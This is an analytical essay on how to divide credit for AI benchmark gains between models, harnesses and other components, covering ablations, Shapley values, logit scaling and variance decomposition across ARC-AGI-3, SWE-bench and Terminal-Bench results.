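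The best score among many noisy ones is usually partly luck. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that measuring a voting harness's accuracy with a standard deviation of half a point takes more than 60 runs of each question. With three runs, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points, and the best-scoring of 50 equally good harnesses would appear about 5 points better than it was. Re-testing the most promising fifth more carefully let independent sampling find a harness about as good as a majority vote of ten answers, so better measurement helped more than a better search in this case.

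### Where the credit goes

On these mathematical problems, ShinkaEvolve's elaborate pipeline added little, and most of the credit should go to the language model and the people who framed the problem. Changing the problem's formulation changed every system's result, which is direct evidence of the people's contribution. The evidence for the language model's contribution is mostly by elimination. Both baselines kept the model, but they also kept an automatic scorer and hundreds or thousands of attempts. Gideoni and colleagues removed the parts of the pipeline that guided the search, but the baselines still searched, because keeping the best of 2,000 programs is itself a search.

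It would also be useful to test replacing the language model with an ordinary numerical optimiser. The optimiser could probably find good values, because the old form of the uncertainty inequality leaves only three numbers to choose. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. They collected 121 runs from four code-evolution systems, took programs from the middle of some runs, and tuned the constants in them with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding good settings in few trials.

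With 24 trials per program, the tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases the tuned program was compared with the best program from the whole run, and in 13 of them it did at least as well. In one extreme case, a run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. On mathematical tasks, then, a conventional optimiser could have done much of the later work. The language model still wrote the program being tuned and identified which constants to adjust, so it keeps the credit for the program's structure but not for the final polishing.

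Their records also suggest why simple sampling does so well. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six steps away from the starting program, so most of the search went into branches that didn't lead to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered 76% of the original score, which suggests that the breakthroughs didn't depend much on a long, carefully managed search history.

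AlphaEvolve's results sometimes depend on other systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a case in which AlphaEvolve found a general construction, an AI agent called Deep Think proved it correct, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. Removing AlphaProof would still have left the construction and an ordinary proof. The other two systems would have had nothing to prove without AlphaEvolve, though that alone doesn't make its part the hardest.

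### Ways that removal can mislead

The most common mistake is comparing systems with unequal computation budgets. Removing search from AlphaGo Zero also removes nearly all of its 5 seconds of computation per move. A fairer comparison would use the saved computation for a larger network or more training, and Jones's results suggest that this could recover much of the lost performance, at least in Hex.

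In code evolution, the unit used to measure a budget can matter as much as the budget's size. ShinkaEvolve mixes cheap and expensive models, so it gets more programs for its money than a system that always uses the best one. Compared with ShinkaEvolve, the baselines did slightly worse when Gideoni and colleagues counted programs instead of dollars. The baselines were much faster, taking 1 to 3 hours per problem compared with about 10 for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once. With a limit of 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

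Lange and colleagues had reached a different conclusion from their own ablation on circle packing, where always starting from the original program did worst and their rule for choosing parents did best. The newer results are consistent with this, since independent sampling also trails ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, but the other eight problems suggest that circle packing isn't typical.

Search is harder to detect when its results are in the training data, especially for language models. The Gemini 2.5 models' training data ended in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's announcement, so the baselines could not have copied its answers. Repeating the experiment with a model from late 2026 would remove that protection, because the model's training data might include the records, the programs that produced them and many discussions of how to improve them. Independent sampling would then look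 better because of search already done in someone else's pipeline.

Looking things up during a run has a similar effect. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that adding outside research to code evolution raised the best score on a circle-packing task from 2.735 to 2.981, and on a molecule-prediction task from 0.797 to 0.815. Some of the credit for these gains belongs to the people who wrote the material the system found.

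Finally, a part may matter only on harder tasks. Feedback was unnecessary for packing circles but essential in the machine learning competitions that Gideoni and colleagues used. Programs there almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had to add a debugging loop to both baselines. Sequential sampling then matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on 6 of 10 competitions, while independent sampling did so on only 2.

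*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira et al., 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of an elaborate pipeline. It compares the full system with a plain evolutionary search and with repeated use of the initial prompt. When packing 26 circles, the plain search needed more than twice as many programs to match the full system. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result of 2.93794. An ablation on 26 circles alone would have suggested that the extra components reduce the number of programs needed but don't improve the best result.

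The developers ran these tests themselves, with three runs per version. They also used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the pipeline may have been compensating for a weak model as well as handling a harder problem. Assumpção and colleagues got similar packings from the full system with Gemini models, but an ablation also requires results from the reduced versions. Running the full and reduced pipelines with both models, on both numbers of circles, would show which explanation is right.

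## Dividing credit when components depend on each other

Testing every combination of parts gives a table of scores, but the table doesn't show how to divide the credit. The usual shortcut is to remove each part in turn from the finished system and count the drop in score as that part's share. When parts depend on each other, these shares don't add up to the total gain.

In the invented example of two models and two harnesses, upgrading both raised the score from 10 to 80, a gain of 70 points. Going back to the older model but keeping the new harness lowers the score by 40 points, and going back to the plain harness but keeping the new model lowers it by 60. The drops add up to 100 because 30 of the points need both upgrades, so both drops include them.

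The shares can also be too small. If a system has two memory features and either one is enough, removing one at a time changes nothing, so both look useless even though removing both might severely hurt performance.

### Interaction and the Shapley value

For two parts A and B, let v(0) be the score with neither part, v(A) and v(B) the scores with one, and v(AB) the score with both. The interaction is

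interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(0)

In the invented example this is 80 − 40 − 20 + 10 = 30. A positive interaction means each part is worth more when the other is present, and a negative one means they overlap. The interaction is also the size of the accounting error, because removing parts one at a time gives shares that add up to the total gain plus the interaction, while adding them one at a time to the baseline gives shares that add up to the total gain minus the interaction.

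The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953, for sharing winnings among players who cooperate. List every order in which the parts could join the system, record how much the score rises when each part joins, and average over the orders. Two parts have only two orders, so

share of A = ½ [v(A) − v(0)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

The newer model adds 10 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its average share is 25. The harness adds 30 or 60, so its share is 45, and the two shares add up to 70. With two parts, the Shapley value gives each part half of the interaction.

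That even split is a convention. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate shares. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but they don't establish which part "really" caused the shared points. The number of scores needed also doubles with each added part, because n parts need 2ⁿ scores. Ten parts would need 1,024.

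### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published enough scores for GPT-6 Astra to do this calculation on a frontier model. It ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter.

Both harnesses let the model play the same games, but they differ in what the model keeps from earlier moves. A reasoning model works through a problem privately before it acts, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

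The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for long sessions. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, a feature OpenAI calls retained reasoning. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
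| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the score rises from 35.2 with no effort in the Standard harness to 98.6 with maximum effort and the adapter, a gain of 63.4 points.

| | Effort | Adapter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added alone to the baseline | 27.5 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
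| Removed alone from the full system | 1.9 | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Shapley share | 14.7 | 48.7 | 63.4 |

The interaction is 98.6 − 62.7 − 96.7 + 35.2 = −25.6 points. Removing each component in turn from the full system would therefore leave 25.6 points of the gain unexplained and credit effort with only 1.9 points. Under the Shapley value, the adapter accounts for about 77% of the gain and effort for about 23%.

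None of these 63.4 points comes from improved training, because all 12 runs used the same weights. The calculation divides the gain between general computation (effort) and the interface (the adapter). The adapter is engineered but contains no strategy for the games. Much of what it preserves is the model's own earlier reasoning, so its share measures how much this model benefits from keeping its work. A weaker model with less useful reasoning to keep might gain much less.

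A Shapley share is also the wrong number for some decisions. For someone who already uses the adapter and is deciding whether to raise the effort setting, the relevant figure is the 1.9 points, since the Standard harness is irrelevant to them. Cost matters too. With the adapter, the run at maximum effort cost $17,332 and the run with no effort cost $23,457. Higher effort was also cheaper in the Standard harness, at $26,098 compared with $49,791, presumably because a model that thinks more per move needs fewer moves. The effort setting does not track the total amount of computation here.

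### The ceiling at 100%

Much of the negative interaction arises because scores can't exceed 100%. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra had only 3.3 points left to gain, so effort could not add the 27.5 points it had added in the Standard harness. This ceiling effect makes two components look redundant even if they do different jobs.

One way to allow for it is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, to the logit scale:

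logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds. A rise from 50% to 75% multiplies the odds by 3, and so does a rise from 90% to about 96.4%, so the two rises are equal on the logit scale. This fits the common experience that the last few points on a benchmark are the hardest to get.

In logits, effort adds 1.13 in the Standard harness and 0.88 with the adapter. The adapter adds 3.99 with no effort and 3.74 at maximum effort. The interaction shrinks to −0.25, about 5% of the total gain of 4.86, compared with 40% in points. The Shapley shares become 1.00 for effort and 3.86 for the adapter, or 21% and 79%. The division of credit hardly changes, but the two contributions are almost independent in logits instead of overlapping heavily as they do in points.

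There are two reasons not to treat the logit scale as the true picture. First, an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so it isn't a simple pass rate and its odds have no natural meaning. Second, the scale magnifies tiny differences near 100%. The adapter scores for "high" and "max" differ by 1.3 points, which is 2.65 logits, more than twice what effort added in the Standard harness. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

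### Choosing which cells to compare

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.7 points lower at "low" effort than at "none", so more effort does not always raise the score. The result therefore depends on which two effort levels go into the formula, though the top and bottom rows are an obvious choice.

| Effort levels compared | Total gain | Effort's share | Adapter's share | Interaction, points | Interaction, logits |
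|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none and max | 63.4 | 14.7 | 48.7 | −25.6 | −0.25 |
| low and max | 81.1 | 22.9 | 58.2 | −44.6 | −1.71 |
| none and high | 64.7 | 11.4 | 53.3 | −16.4 | +2.73 |
| none and low | 62.8 | −8.2 | 71.0 | +19.0 | +1.45 |

The adapter gets most of the credit in every row, so that conclusion is fairly solid. Effort's share ranges from −8.2 to 22.9 points. On the logit scale, the interaction stays near zero if "xhigh" replaces "max", but becomes large and positive if "high" replaces it. Reporting only the first row could make the two parts look independent.

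ARC Prize doesn't explain the dip at "low". It may just be a bad run. Another possibility is that with effort set to "none", Astra reasons in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, while at "low" it moves some of that work into private reasoning, which the harness discards. That would fit the adapter column, where "low" scored slightly higher than "none". Comparing the notes from the two runs would be an easy way to check.

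If the dip is real, it is also an interaction that will remain on any scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones, because going from "none" to "low" lowers the score in one harness and raises it in the other. A ceiling effect, by contrast, can disappear if the top of the scale is stretched.

Changing the harness also seems to reverse the ranking of two models. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With its adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, which must come from a different set-up than the 81.2% and is presumably its adapter score. If so, which model is better on this benchmark depends on the harness. However, the adapter scores would be only 2.3 points apart, so another run could put Fable 5.2 ahead with adapters too.

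The adapter also contains two features, retained reasoning and compaction, and counting them separately could change effort's share even though the system stays the same. With three parts, effort joins first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and between the two features in the rest. Effort adds 27.5 points when it joins first and 1.9 when it joins last. Nobody has published what it adds when only one of the two features is on. If that is also 27.5, effort's share rises from 14.7 to 19.0 points, and if it is 1.9, the share falls to 10.4.

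### What the launch comparison mixed together

In July 2026, before Astra came out, OpenAI tested the two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the public set of ARC-AGI-3 games. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Sol followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained, and it spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. OpenAI reports that compaction then raised the score further, but gives no separate score for either feature. The test is good evidence that the two together matter a great deal. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra point the same way.

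When OpenAI launched Astra in September, many people compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW had earlier repeated the comparison without this caveat. With both models in the Standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points, which is still very large.

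The published data don't allow a proper division of the full gain between the new model and the new harness, because there doesn't seem to be a score for Sol with the adapter on the same semi-private games. A Hacker News commenter quoted a note on the launch page in which OpenAI put Sol "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the newer harness, but that is an estimate. ARC Prize still listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in November. The public-set score of 38.3% can't substitute for the missing score, because the games are different. ARC Prize says that the public games are harder, yet Sol did better on them in the official harness, scoring 13.3% compared with 7.8%.

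They do limit what the division could be. Let x stand for Sol's missing score, and use the Standard and adapter scores for Astra at maximum effort, assuming that Sol's 7.8% also came from maximum effort. The total gain is then 90.8 points, and the Shapley shares are

model: (153.5 − x) / 2

harness: (x + 28.1) / 2

The model gets more than half the credit as long as x is below 62.7, Astra's score in the Standard harness. If x is between 20 and 40, which would include OpenAI's estimate, the model's share is between about 57 and 67 points. So the headline comparison exaggerated how much the model had improved, but the new model probably still deserves most of the credit for the gain. "The model" here includes everything OpenAI changed in producing the new weights, and the calculation can't separate better training methods from more data or a larger network.

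This is consistent with the earlier result that the adapter mattered most. That calculation held Astra's weights fixed and varied the harness and the effort. Comparing Sol with Astra also changes the weights, and the improvement in the weights is large.

### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize built its benchmark to test how well a system adapts to something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper, says the games avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on basic abilities that people share. ARC Prize argues that a single minimal harness suits this purpose because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because a model that needs special software to keep track of a simple game still lacks something. ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence to be able to solve the games under these conditions.

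ARC Prize also has evidence that custom harnesses can hide a lack of general ability. The Decoder covers the dispute with OpenAI in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Its earlier article on tests by ARC Prize and Duke University reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If the leaderboard counted results from such harnesses, it could end up ranking the people who write them.

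OpenAI argues that the minimal harness isn't neutral. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long, and they run the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that removes both features tests the model under conditions few customers will encounter. OpenAI adds that Sol had completed *Pokémon FireRed* and other games, which made its very low score on small puzzles hard to believe.

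The Duke result is strong evidence against harnesses written for particular games, but we can learn little from it about the adapter, which has no game-specific content. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has accepted this distinction. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark while allowing general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

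An identical harness doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% without it, according to Faisal, a loss of 47.7 points. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 29.7 points. If 97.72% is Fable 5.2's adapter score, it loses only 16.5. The Standard ranking therefore depends on both how well each model solves the games and how well it performs without its usual memory. In July, there was also a question about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

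OpenAI's objection also weakens ARC Prize's earlier explanation of why GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records, and attributed the scores to failures such as noticing what an action did without working out the general rule. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then dropped it, moving through comparisons with *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. ARC Prize described this as a failure to compress observations into a theory.

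But a player that loses its reasoning after every move would also keep reopening settled questions. In PRO-LONG, the same model did much better with a searchable log of its moves, though it also had code tools and played different games. The replays probably describe the behaviour correctly but overstate the model's share of the blame. They are still useful because some errors, such as mistaking a game for *Breakout*, don't look like memory problems.

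The adapter score is the better guide for someone choosing a model to use through its maker's own interface. The Standard score is more useful for comparing today's strongest models, simply because they have not reached the maximum on it. Using two harnesses is misleading mainly when a comparison takes one score from each. ARC Prize's own list of results still mixes them, with GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6.2's 100% in the same column.

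### Removing a part the model was trained with

If a model always kept its reasoning during training, removing that reasoning at test time lowers the score partly because the setup no longer matches training, as happens when a model is moved to an unfamiliar harness. The score also drops because the model loses the information in that reasoning, and people usually mean only this second effect by a component's contribution.

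Retraining without a feature can separate the feature's contribution from the effect of testing a model under conditions it wasn't trained for. As an invented example, suppose a model trained with retained reasoning scores 99 with it and 63 without it, while an otherwise identical model trained from the start without it scores 80. Removing retained reasoning from the first model lowers the score by 36 points, but training without it lowers the score by only 19. The other 17 points come from the mismatch between the first model's training and the test.

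Some of the AlphaGeometry ablations worked like this, because Trinh and colleagues trained versions of the network without one of the two training stages. The test that turned off AlphaGo Zero's search, however, used a network that had already learned from that search, so it made search look less important than it was. Removing a part from a trained model understates the part's importance if the model has learned to imitate it, and exaggerates its importance if the model has learned to depend on it.

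Nobody outside OpenAI can do the retraining for Astra, but the published results give some hints. Losing old moves and conclusions would hurt any player, however it was trained, so part of the adapter's effect is surely a real contribution. Fox and colleagues' result supports this, because their log raised GPT-5.5's score by 17 points even though the model had presumably never trained with it.

Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with visible notes alone, so a version of Astra trained to write everything important into its notes might recover much of what it loses in the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 70.3% there, compared with 62.7% for its predecessor, though OpenAI may have improved its general ability rather than its note-taking.

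The results with effort set to "none" are the most puzzling. The model should have little or no private reasoning to retain at that setting, yet the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points, more than at maximum effort. Either compaction produced most of the gain, or "none" still leaves some hidden reasoning for the adapter to keep. If compaction was responsible, much of OpenAI's argument about discarded reasoning would apply less to Astra than it did to Sol. Running the adapter with each feature switched on separately would distinguish between these explanations without any retraining.

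How much the mismatch matters depends on what the score is for. A company that plans to run Astra in its own software, without retained reasoning or compaction, will see the whole drop, so 62.7% is a better estimate for that company than a retrained twin's score would be. A researcher who wants to know whether these features were necessary for solving the games needs the retrained twin's score. A first experiment could use less compute by giving an open-weight model brief additional training in the reduced harness before testing it. If the score recovers quickly, the drop in the original ablation came mostly from the model's unfamiliarity with the reduced harness.

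## Measuring the harness's share across many agents

Shapley shares divide one system's gain among its parts. People reading a leaderboard of a hundred agents usually want to know whether the scores differ mainly because of the models or the harnesses. Variance decomposition addresses this by splitting the variation in scores into portions associated with the model, the harness, the pairing of the two, and chance.

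### How to split the spread

Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance. In the invented example of two models and two harnesses, the scores were 10, 40, 20 and 80, with a mean of 37.5. The newer model averages 50, so its effect is +12.5, and the older model's is −12.5. The rich harness has an effect of +22.5 and the plain one −22.5. If these effects just added up, the newer model in the rich harness would score 72.5. It scores 80, so the pair effect is the other 7.5 points, and it is the same size for the other three pairs. The squared effects are 156.25 for the model, 506.25 for the harness and 56.25 for the pair, which are 22%, 70% and 8% of the variance.

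Real scores also vary by chance, so the experimenter has to run each combination more than once. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and wrote each score as

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + pair effect + run noise

When every model runs in every harness equally often, the squared effects add up exactly to the total variation. The harness and pair effects together made up about a quarter of that total. Wang and colleagues count the whole pair effect towards the harness. This is a convention, as is the Shapley value's even split.

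The calculation needs a crossed design. Suppose company A's model runs only in A's harness and scores 70, while company B's model runs only in B's harness and scores 60. The 10-point gap could come from the models, the harnesses or both, and running more tasks would not show which.

Even in a perfect crossed design, the harness's share depends on which models take part. In this invented example, the harnesses are equally varied in both columns:

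| | Very unequal models | Nearly equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of models, in points | 20 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of harnesses, in points | 5 | 5 |
| Model variance | 400 | 25 |
| Harness variance | 25 | 25 |
| Harness's share | 6% | 50% |

Moving to a harness that is one standard deviation better adds 5 points in either column, whether the harness's share is 6% or 50%. The share therefore doesn't show how many points a better harness would add.

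### The split on two coding leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test takers are runs, each pairing a model with a harness, and the questions are tasks. For each run and task, the equation is

logit P(solved) = β₀ + μ + γ + δ − xβ − ε

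- β₀ sets the overall success rate.
- μ is the model's effect, which is the same in every run of that model.
- γ is the harness's effect, which is the same in every run of that harness.
- δ is whatever remains of the run's ability after adding the model and harness effects. Bulut calls it the pair term.
- xβ is the part of the task's difficulty that goes with known features, such as which software project it comes from.
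- ε is the rest of the task's difficulty.

The equation treats μ, γ and δ as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, each with its own variance. Each term's share is its variance divided by the sum of all three, so the shares exclude differences between tasks.

Bulut fitted this to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and to 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 89 command-line tasks that Lee and colleagues also used.

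| Data | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The top row is the least reliable. Of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified, 93 appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. For most of these runs, the split between model and harness depends more on the assumption of normal distributions than on the data.

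To find the part of the leaderboard where models and harnesses cross, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness appeared with only one model, until no such runs remained. That left 10 models and 10 harnesses. The harness's 14% share has an interval of 2% to 39%, which includes the 38% from the full leaderboard. The interval for the model's share is 54% to 93%.

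The harness's share also fell for a reason unrelated to crossing. The models in the crossed part happen to differ much more from one another, as in the left column of the invented example. Their variance tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11, while the harness variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the harness variance had stayed at 1.19, the harness's share would still have dropped to about 18%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better evidence. More than half of its models appear in several harnesses, most runs made five attempts at each task, and the interval for the harness's share is much narrower, from 4% to 14%. But a small share still allows useful gains. A harness variance of 0.22 means a standard deviation of 0.47 logits, so a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to about 62%. In the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, a harness one standard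 deviation better than average would raise it to about 72%.

Knowing the harness helped surprisingly little with prediction. Bulut predicted the scores of held-out SWE-bench runs whose model and harness had both appeared in other runs, but never together. The full equation was off by 7.4 points on average, while averaging the same model's other runs was off by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench the equation did slightly better than the model average, with an error of 4.1 points compared with 4.9.

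The pair term is small but hard to interpret. Some of it is real interaction between model and harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result in the crossed data, 53%, with an agent from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. The term also includes luck and unlabelled differences, such as a newer harness version or more attempts. It is also sensitive to bad data. Including two runs with corrupted result files would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

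None of these shares is a causal effect. Teams choose their models and harnesses together, and a company with a strong model may also employ better harness engineers.

### Why other studies report different shares

*How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also analyses Terminal-Bench 2.0 but reaches a very different conclusion. It reports that the harness matters as much as the model, because picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model.

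A component's share of the variance can differ from the gain available by picking its best option. Suppose five models average 20, 60, 62, 64 and 66 points, and five harnesses change any model's score by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The harnesses account for less than 3% of the variance, because most of the spread comes from the one weak model, which nobody would choose. Moving from the middle option to the best one adds 4 points for the model and 4 for the harness.

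This probably explains only part of the disagreement. Bulut estimates that the standard deviation on Terminal-Bench is 1.55 logits for models and 0.47 for harnesses. If both were normally distributed, the best of 50 models would be about 3.5 logits above average, and the best of 50 harnesses only about 1. The two gains would be equal only if the good models were bunched together at the top or the comparison covered a narrower range of models. Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates the gain, as it did with the competition-mathematics harnesses that Gideoni and colleagues tested.

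The conclusion doesn't hold for every pair of models. Lee and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, at 29.8% in mini-swe-agent and 37.6% in the harness their search produced. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.4% with a harness from the same search. The better harness raised Haiku's score by about 8 points, and moving from Haiku to the larger model added almost 39 more.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in 2026 that harnesses explained more of the variation in benchmark scores than models did, after controlling for cost. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and price for 18 models on several benchmarks. The benchmark and the logarithm of the price together explained about 52% of the variance in scores on the logit scale. Adding the identity of the harness to these two predictors improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

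Holding price fixed reduces the share of performance attributed to the model. Better models tend to cost more, so controlling for price already accounts for much of their advantage. The price also depends on the harness, because a wasteful harness uses more tokens for the same answer. The result therefore applies to someone with a fixed budget. In the strongest cases, Gundlach and colleagues saw the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost after changing the harness. They compare this to two years of falling AI prices, at roughly tenfold a year.

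The data also limit the claim. Most of the harnesses were built for one benchmark, and they were usually compared with a single general-purpose harness. The weaker that general-purpose harness was, the more valuable the specialised ones would have looked.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed accuracy on the same leaderboard without holding price fixed, and found about even odds that harnesses varied more than models. So the range of agents on this leaderboard probably explains some of the high harness share, and the price adjustment adds to it. The paper also found that harnesses often change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score much.

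Hardy and colleagues measured the reliability of agent rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking would hold under a new choice of tasks and harnesses. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, which include the harness, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the models' figure by less than 0.1, because the ranking would still be based on two or three harnesses.

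The lowest shares come from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The model explained 2.65% of the variance and the harness 0.29%, which seems to leave neither of them much credit. But they divided up the variance in single attempts, each either solved or failed. Most of that comes from some tasks being harder than others and from variation between individual attempts. Dropping those two rows gives a split that is comparable with Bulut's:

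| Source of variance | Share across single attempts | Share across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% | Excluded |
| Everything left over | 65.0% | Excluded |
| Model | 2.65% | 80% |
| Harness | 0.29% | 9% |
| Pair | 0.36% | 11% |

The right-hand column is close to Bulut's result where models and harnesses are crossed. The two studies' results agree when calculated with the same denominator, although nine agents are too few for a precise estimate.

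The split in this experiment also depends heavily on one model. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% in every harness, while a weaker model, Inkling, scored between 84.1% and 91.6%. Without Inkling, the model's share of the spread falls from 80% to about 33%. The remaining scores span only about two points, so much of that new split could be chance.

A narrow range of harnesses has the opposite effect. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents and attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the harness. The three models included GPT-4o, from 2024, and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two harnesses were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model called tools. The result is good evidence that those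 two loops were about equally useful, but not much evidence about more elaborate harnesses.

### Results from controlled runs

Gaps in points are easier to use than shares, because adding a weak model to the comparison doesn't shrink them. The largest crossed experiment is in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. The scores give partial credit for partly finished work. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode.

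Part of the Qwen gap comes from a mismatch between Qwen and Goose's tools. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen tried to call tools that didn't exist in Goose 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for a tool to read files. In Goose, models have to read text files through the command line, which the other models did. OpenCode has a file-reading tool, so the problem never arose there. Goose was the best harness for two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash, so the gap doesn't mean that either Qwen or Goose is simply bad.

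The published scores also allow a variance split, and leaving out one or two models changes it drastically:

| Models included | Model | Harness | Pair and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Also without Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Qwen performs poorly with two of the harnesses, which inflates the pair share in the top row. Gemma is consistently weak, which inflates the model's share in the middle row. In the bottom row, which covers eight fairly similar models, the harness's share is nearly as large as the model's. Since all three rows describe the same experiment, no single percentage can summarize its result.

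Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. But Nanobot had the lowest score with six of the ten models, which would be unlikely if the harnesses were equally good.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured chance directly by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed the pass/fail outcome of 13% of the tasks. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

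No harness was consistently best across the models tested. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about 2 points. This is strong evidence that typical differences between good, widely used harnesses are small on this benchmark.

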